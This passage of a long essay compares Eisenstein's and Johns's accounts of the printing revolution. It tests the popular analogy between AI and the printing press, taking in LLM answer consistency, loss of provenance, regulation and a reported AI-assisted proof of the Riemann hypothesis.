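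Governments copied the method. After parliament granted Henry VIII a tax for war with France in 1512, Cardinal Wolsey ordered printed forms with blanks for officials to complete. Stallybrass concluded from these cases that the most radical effect of printing was to make people write by hand. Far more people had to be able to fill in a name and a date, even though clerks no longer had to know how to copy out a whole Bible.

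This changes the meaning of a fact that critics had used against Eisenstein. McKitterick, following the historian Adam Fox, held that speech, manuscript and print stayed in balance for centuries and that print did not replace the other two. Stallybrass replied that much of the later handwriting existed because of print. He was right about printed forms, but his explanation does not cover all handwriting. John Donne's poems survive in several thousand handwritten copies, many of them made long before the poems were printed. Those readers were continuing an older way of sharing texts, without any printed form to prompt them.

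Stallybrass also pointed out that books made up only 14 per cent of the value of British print production in the 1907 census. This figure is weak evidence about 1500, and Eisenstein might have complained of another jump over hundreds of years. The fifteenth-century print runs are much better evidence.

The indulgences support Eisenstein's case less than Stallybrass suggested. They show that printing had large effects very early, which supports her against anyone who dates the printing revolution to the age of steam. But those effects depended little on fixity. A buyer had no need to compare his copy with anyone else's or to keep it for later scholars to correct. He relied on the Church's authority, which the preacher demonstrated by showing him a papal document with hanging seals. This is credit in Johns's sense, and it came from an institution much older than the press. The press added the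 ability to make a great many forms quickly and cheaply.

### Towns with presses and towns without

Economists have tried to measure print's effects by comparing towns. This is difficult because printers went where the customers were. A rich town with a university was more likely both to attract a press and to produce astronomers, so presses and astronomers could be correlated even if the press had no effect.

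To get round this, researchers use an instrumental variable, which is something that made a town more likely to get a press but had no other connection with the outcome studied. The usual choice is distance from Mainz, because printers spread from there across Europe in roughly concentric circles, so nearby towns tended to get presses sooner. Researchers then use only the differences in adoption that distance predicts, and ignore those that might come from wealth or learning. Jeremiah Dittmar (2011) applied the method to the growth of cities, and Jared Rubin (2014) to the spread of Protestantism.

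Jara-Figueroa, Yu and Hidalgo (2017), in *How the medium shapes the message*, applied it to famous people. They used two collections of biographies, one of people with Wikipedia articles in more than fifteen languages and one of about three thousand scientists and artists from printed encyclopedias. They identified which towns had presses from a catalogue of books printed before 1501.

They first counted, worldwide and relative to population, how many people born each year later became famous. This rate stayed flat for about 1,500 years, then rose by more than half around the time of Gutenberg. When they counted only people in government, religion and the humanities, the rise disappeared. They inferred that printing had brought a new elite of scientists and artists into the record.

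They then compared 5,335 European towns. Having a press by 1500 raised the logarithm of the number of famous scientists born in a town by 0.222, and of artists by 0.302, which are increases of about 25 and 35 per cent. These percentages are rough, because most of the towns must have produced no famous scientists. For political leaders the estimate was 0.130, which was not statistically significant, and Jara-Figueroa and colleagues concluded that printing had affected scientists and artists but not politicians. That contrast is too sharp, because the estimate for political leaders has a standard error of 0.081. Its plausible range therefore runs from just below zero to about 0.29, which includes the estimate for scientists.

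A second test compared about seventy towns, all with presses, to see whether those that printed earlier also had their first famous scientist earlier. For each year sooner that a town printed its first book, its first famous scientist was born about thirteen years sooner. Taken literally, this means a ten-year delay in getting a press would have put off a town's first famous scientist by 130 years. That is hard to believe, and suggests that distance from Mainz reflects something besides printing.

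Distance from Mainz may also have affected the number of famous people through trade. Mainz is on the Rhine, in the band of trading towns that ran from the Low Countries towards northern Italy, so towns far from Mainz were usually far from that trade as well. Jara-Figueroa and colleagues assert that distance could affect the number of famous people only through printing, but their main comparison includes no other variable, not even the size of the town. The same worry applies to religion, since towns near Mainz were generally also nearer to Luther.

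The measure of fame causes another problem. Printing may have led more people to become scientists, or it may have preserved the names of scientists who would otherwise have been forgotten. The study can't separate these effects, and it concludes that communication technologies shape the historical record. Its twentieth-century results are consistent with this, since countries with more radios and televisions produced more famous performers and athletes but not more scientists. If print mainly preserved reputations, the finding supports Eisenstein's argument about survival much more than her claim that print changed how people investigated nature.

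Even a flawless study of this kind would leave the argument between Eisenstein and Johns largely open, because comparing towns with and without presses measures the combined effect of several changes. Books became cheaper, and across Europe their price fell by nearly two thirds between 1450 and 1500. Printers might compete with one another. Skilled craftsmen and learned editors moved in, and town councils or guilds made rules for them.

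Such a comparison probably tests fixity less than print's other properties. A printed book is as uniform in a town without a press as in the town that printed it, and books were traded between towns. London readers around 1500, for example, relied heavily on imports from the Continent. If fixity alone mattered, towns that bought their books from elsewhere should have done nearly as well as towns that printed them. A large advantage for the printing towns would suggest that something local mattered more, such as lower prices, quicker access to new pamphlets or the people who gathered around a print shop. In the spread of Protestantism, which Rubin studied, a pamphlet could win over a town within weeks even if no two copies matched.

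To isolate the effect of fixity, historians would have to compare cases where the supply of books was roughly the same but printers reproduced them with differing accuracy. They could follow one set of astronomical tables through its manuscripts, authorised editions and pirated editions, and count the errors that each new version removed and added.

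## What each reading implies when AI is called a new printing press

In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a United States Senate subcommittee that AI "can be a printing press moment." He went on, "We have to work together to make it so," according to the transcript in Down To Earth's *If AI goes wrong, it can go quite wrong*. He then turned to how OpenAI is organised, without explaining which effect of printing he had in mind. CNN (2023) reported that he also asked for government regulation.

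People who make the comparison usually mean one of four things, and the two historians' work supports them to different degrees.

| Claim about AI | Eisenstein on print | Johns on print |
|---|---|---|
| More people gain access to knowledge | Strong support for scholars who could already read, little for anyone else | Pirates spread copies widely but made their wording less certain |
| Knowledge becomes more stable | Her central claim, under the name of fixity | True only where people worked to make texts stable |
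| Established authorities weaken | True in some places, depending on what councils and princes did | New authorities grew up around the press, such as the Stationers' Company |
| Society needs new institutions | She admired learned printers but seldom made fixity depend on them | His central claim, under the name of credit |

### Wider access

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, makes the access claim in Brookings' *Gutenberg’s message to the AI era* (2024). He writes that cheap printing freed information from "the priestly and powerful" and "democratized" inquiry. He cites neither historian. He also says AI does a different job from the press, since printing distributed information and AI speeds up its analysis. We can therefore learn little about AI from his history of access, even if it is correct.

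Sonja Drimmer, a historian of art and books, disputes the history itself in *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge* (2025) by asking what that slogan could mean. If it refers to pressing words onto a surface, ancient Mesopotamian seals already did that. If it refers to Gutenberg's machine, that machine depended on paper, roads, and customers who could already read. If it only means that more people could afford books, "democratize" is the wrong word, because owning a product doesn't give anyone a vote. Drimmer adds that much of what printers sold was rubbish.

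Drimmer doesn't mention Johns, but her point about paper, roads and readers is close to his argument that a press does nothing until people put it to use. Eisenstein doesn't give the slogan much support either, since she confined her study to people who could already read. The smaller claim that books became much cheaper still holds, but printing took a while to become a sound business. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's notes on a March 2026 interview with the historian Ada Palmer, Gutenberg went bankrupt in the 1450s, as did the bank that foreclosed on him and his apprentices, partly because paper was so expensive.

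Drimmer names Altman and the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten as users of the slogan, but she quotes neither. Altman's statement to the Senate was more guarded than the slogan, since he said that AI could become like the press and that this would take work. Drimmer's complaint that boosters rarely say what AI is supposed to do in return does apply to his statement.

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, psychologists who study how children learn, offer a more careful version of the access claim in *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023). They argue that large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to generate new text, should be seen as cultural technologies rather than individual agents. Cultural technologies, such as writing, print and libraries, pass on and reorganise what people already know. Gopnik returned to the theme with Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans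 in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025).

This fits Eisenstein's account of dissemination and reorganization, since someone who can question a large part of the written record in plain language benefits in much the same way her scholars did. But Yiu and colleagues also note that print let many people receive the same information at the same time. Chatbots don't, because they compose a separate answer for each user.

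### Whether AI makes knowledge more stable

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel around the start of 2024 (*Patrick Collison — Why Silicon Valley's most talented should leave*), Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, gave a reason why the sameness of printed copies matters. Crediting the French sociologist Bruno Latour, he suggested that print helped cause the scientific revolution by making knowledge more rigid. When an observation contradicted a manuscript, a reader could always blame the copyist. Print made that excuse much less plausible, so the mismatch counted against the theory.

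The young Tycho, checking two sets of printed tables against the sky, is a good example of what Collison meant, but Collison was talking about the value of writing things down inside a company. Patel replied that companies with a lot of writing might benefit from AI first, because a model could read their records. He was treating text as raw material for AI, which doesn't show that AI makes anything more rigid. If anything, AI seems to make things less rigid, because a user who gets a wrong answer from an LLM can blame a bad run, much as a medieval reader blamed the copyist.

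Working Library's *Typographical disfixity* uses Eisenstein's passage on fixity to argue that LLMs undo what print achieved, because they remix the text they take in instead of reproducing it faithfully. The essay raises the concern that they do this in such volume that readers may lose sight of the originals, and that people will come to suspect all text.

AI remixes text without altering the original printed books and saved files. The danger to them is a problem of access, that readers will stop finding them. The fear that people will suspect all text is about trust, and Johns is more useful than Eisenstein on that problem. The Londoners he describes had plenty of reason to be suspicious, and they responded by developing ways to tell good books from bad.

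### One question, put twice

Suppose that two people ask the same LLM when Copernicus's *De revolutionibus* reached its second edition. The correct answer is 1566.

The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer set by training it on text. The developer can copy the weights exactly onto thousands of machines, something no early printer could do with a book. To answer a question, the software uses the weights to calculate how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It usually picks partly at random, so two answers to the same question can diverge early on. One person may get only the date and another a paragraph about Copernicus that includes the date. Occasionally one of them may get the wrong date. An operator can set the software to always pick the most likely word, which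 removes most of the variation, but a slightly different wording of the question could still change the answer.

Eisenstein's "fixity" covered several properties, and AI models have only some of them. Copies of a model's weights are identical, but its answers to the same question may differ. An answer survives only if somebody saves it, and a company can withdraw the model that produced it. A reader who catches a wrong date can't publish an erratum for other readers, because they may have received different answers. The developer can retrain the model and change what everyone gets from then on, which no printer could do to books already sold. But people who relied on the old answer won't hear about the change.

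In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently 18 models get easy questions right. The 544 questions involve tasks such as counting mugs in a picture or following a simple rule. Hamza Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that the questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout.

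On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. When Kelly and colleagues required success across repeated tries and close variants, the average fell to 85.8 per cent, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4. Much of this drop comes from small error rates compounding over repeated tries. A model with a 97 per cent chance of being right on each of four independent tries gets all four right about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885).

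The drop is still informative, because a model that always failed the same few families and never failed the others would score about the same on both measures. Each of the top five models got at least one right answer in every family. Their errors were scattered, more like a copyist's slips than like the missing "not" in the Wicked Bible, which appeared throughout an edition.

This evidence has limits. The stricter score combines repeated runs with variants, so a model may have failed one variant every time and passed the rest, which would be a stable error. The test also measures whether answers are correct, so two answers that differ in every word can both pass. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts, so the scores probably understate how reliable models are on easy questions. And 73 per cent of the wrong answers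 involved looking at pictures, which has little to do with giving the date of a book.

### Whether LLMs must lose the source

Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) complain in *AI is (not) the new*, much as Drimmer does, that nobody who compares AI to the printing press specifies what is being compared. They propose that anyone comparing two technologies should name the activity each one affects, the principle by which each organises knowledge, and the mechanism that carries out the principle. For example, a library catalogue and an LLM both help people find things out, but the catalogue points to a document and the LLM infers an answer.

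They then divide a technology's consequences into structural ones, which the mechanism itself produces, and contingent ones, which depend on institutions and choices. Using the press as their example, they class its ability to make thousands of identical texts as structural, and the splitting of the Catholic Church as contingent, because the split required translators and friendly princes. They cite Eisenstein for this and don't mention Johns.

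Johns would dispute Qadri and colleagues' claim that print permanently eliminated the drift and error of hand-copying, because early printers corrected pages partway through a run and pirates introduced new mistakes. Qadri and colleagues also write that a technology cannot operate without making its structural consequences possible. The press made both identical copies and a lasting schism possible but guaranteed neither, so both count as structural if the word means "made possible," and neither does if it means "guaranteed."

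The distinction matters most for Qadri and colleagues' claim about provenance, the traceable origin of a claim or text. They argue that LLMs lose provenance by design, because training breaks texts into fragments and blends the patterns among them, leaving no separate source to point to when the model answers. A sentence from a peer-reviewed paper and one from a chat forum can come out in identical prose. Many products now have the model search for documents first and write its answer from what it finds (retrieval-augmented generation). Qadri and colleagues accept that this makes the loss partial, but they argue that it doesn't solve the problem, because the user still reads the model's version instead of the document.

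Qadri and colleagues' argument is well supported for answers that a model gives from its weights alone. Nobody can tell from the weights which training texts produced a particular sentence, the way a reader can look up who signed an encyclopedia entry. But developers could publish their training data and do more to trace a model's outputs, and Qadri and colleagues admit that this makes the line between structural and contingent contestable.

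But most readers want a document that supports an answer and don't need to know which texts shaped it. A historian who writes a sentence from memory has also blended many sources, and then looks up a reference so that others can check. An LLM with a search tool can supply a link in the same way. The link may be wrong, or the document may not support the sentence, but the reader can open it and find out. The accuracy of such citations has to be measured separately for each product. If developers can improve it by changing how a system searches and quotes, the loss of provenance in this sense is contingent. Qadri and colleagues come close to conceding this when they recommend systems that are allowed to use only what they have retrieved.

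They also make the older arrangement sound more reliable than it was. In their account, an index provides provenance because a reader can always follow it back to a source with an author and an institution behind it. But a name on a book didn't always mean that the author endorsed it. Flamsteed's star catalogue of 1712 carried his name, and he burned as much of it as he could get. Readers could trust that a text came from its named author only after registers, reputations and rules had developed.

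### Authorities and rules

The technology investor Daniel Gross expects nearly the opposite of those who think AI will repeat the Reformation. In remarks published in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Gross on the printing press and GPT* (2024), he calls the LLM agent a kind of "anti-book" and describes its effect as "a kind of Reformation in reverse." He argues that books spread ideas and persuaded people to act on them, whereas an LLM summarises a belief so neatly that people notice how it connects to others and realise they have been following a creed.

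Qadri and colleagues instead expect summaries to hide disagreement. An LLM tends to return the most common pattern in its training text, so it can present a disputed question as settled without showing the user which views it left out. This would have worried Eisenstein, who argued that Copernicus learned from the disagreements among his books. A reader given a single summary of those books might have seen nothing to explain. Still, an LLM will often set out the disagreement if a user asks. Neither Gross nor Qadri and colleagues measure how summaries affect people's beliefs, and Eisenstein's evidence on religion suggests that the effect will vary with local institutions.

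The journalism professor Jeff Jarvis is much closer to Johns, though he doesn't mention him in his interview for the World Economic Forum's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*. Jarvis says there that people did not trust early print at all, because anybody could print a pamphlet and its provenance was unclear, and that they put more trust in people they knew. His claim is too broad for the evidence, since buyers of printed indulgences trusted them readily because they trusted the Church.

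Jarvis doubts that regulation is the answer for AI and would rather bring historians, psychologists and ethicists into the discussion. Wheeler wants to regulate what AI does rather than the technology itself. He cites the precedent of Pope Leo X, who could not control presses scattered across Europe and so in 1515 forbade anyone to publish a book without the Church's approval. Wheeler calls this rule ham-handed but thinks Leo was right to target what the presses produced. He recommends audits, transparency and new expert agencies.

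The 1515 decree is a weak precedent, since Luther's quarrel with Rome began two years later and printers spread it widely. The London that Johns describes is a better one, but it doesn't support Wheeler's advice. The Stationers' Company mainly regulated the people who made books. The nearest equivalent for AI would be rules for developers, which Wheeler thinks may be impossible to apply to thousands of separate models.

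Johns's evidence doesn't support Jarvis's reluctance to regulate either. Both private bodies and the state helped to make print trustworthy. Members also used the private bodies for their own ends, as Peter Cole did with the Stationers' register and Newton with the Royal Society. Anyone who cites Johns to argue for new AI institutions should expect the people who run them to do the same.

### A proof that no press could find

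The comparison with print no longer holds when AI discovers something. Yiu and colleagues argued in 2023 that LLMs are good at passing on knowledge but have difficulty producing it. They asked adults, young children and models how to hold a hot cup of coffee without a sleeve. The adults and children usually chose a plant pot, which would work, while the models of the time tended to choose a coffee lid, which is only associated with coffee.

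That limit has not lasted. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. A press can only copy a proof that somebody has already found. Eisenstein could explain why Copernicus had better materials to think with, but in her account he still had to do the thinking. "Cultural technology" may still describe much of what an AI system does, but the label leaves out its part in making discoveries.

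Eisenstein's argument about fixity does apply to the finished proof. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anyone can copy the file exactly, run the checker and, if something is wrong, identify the line. Kelly and colleagues mention the formal proof in the same paper that records models failing to count mugs. The two facts are compatible because a model whose answers vary from run to run can still produce a text that stays the same for every reader, if somebody saves it.

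The proof's acceptance also looks like a case of what Johns called credit, although this extends his argument well beyond his 1998 book. Nobody could read the proof's 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the checker and its library of mathematics, certified it the next day after several independent checks, which they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, used his own computer checks to confirm both this proof and a 76,000-line version that had appeared on 25 November.

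Most people who accept the result have not run the checks themselves. They trust that the checker works, that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, and that the people who ran the checks reported them honestly. Fellows of the Royal Society relied on their perusers in much the same way, but a fellow who doubted a peruser had to read the book and back his own judgment against another gentleman's. A mathematician who distrusts the Lean community can run the same file through the checker. Reputation therefore matters less here than it did in the 1660s, but people still have to read the formal statement and agree that it expresses what Riemann conjectured.
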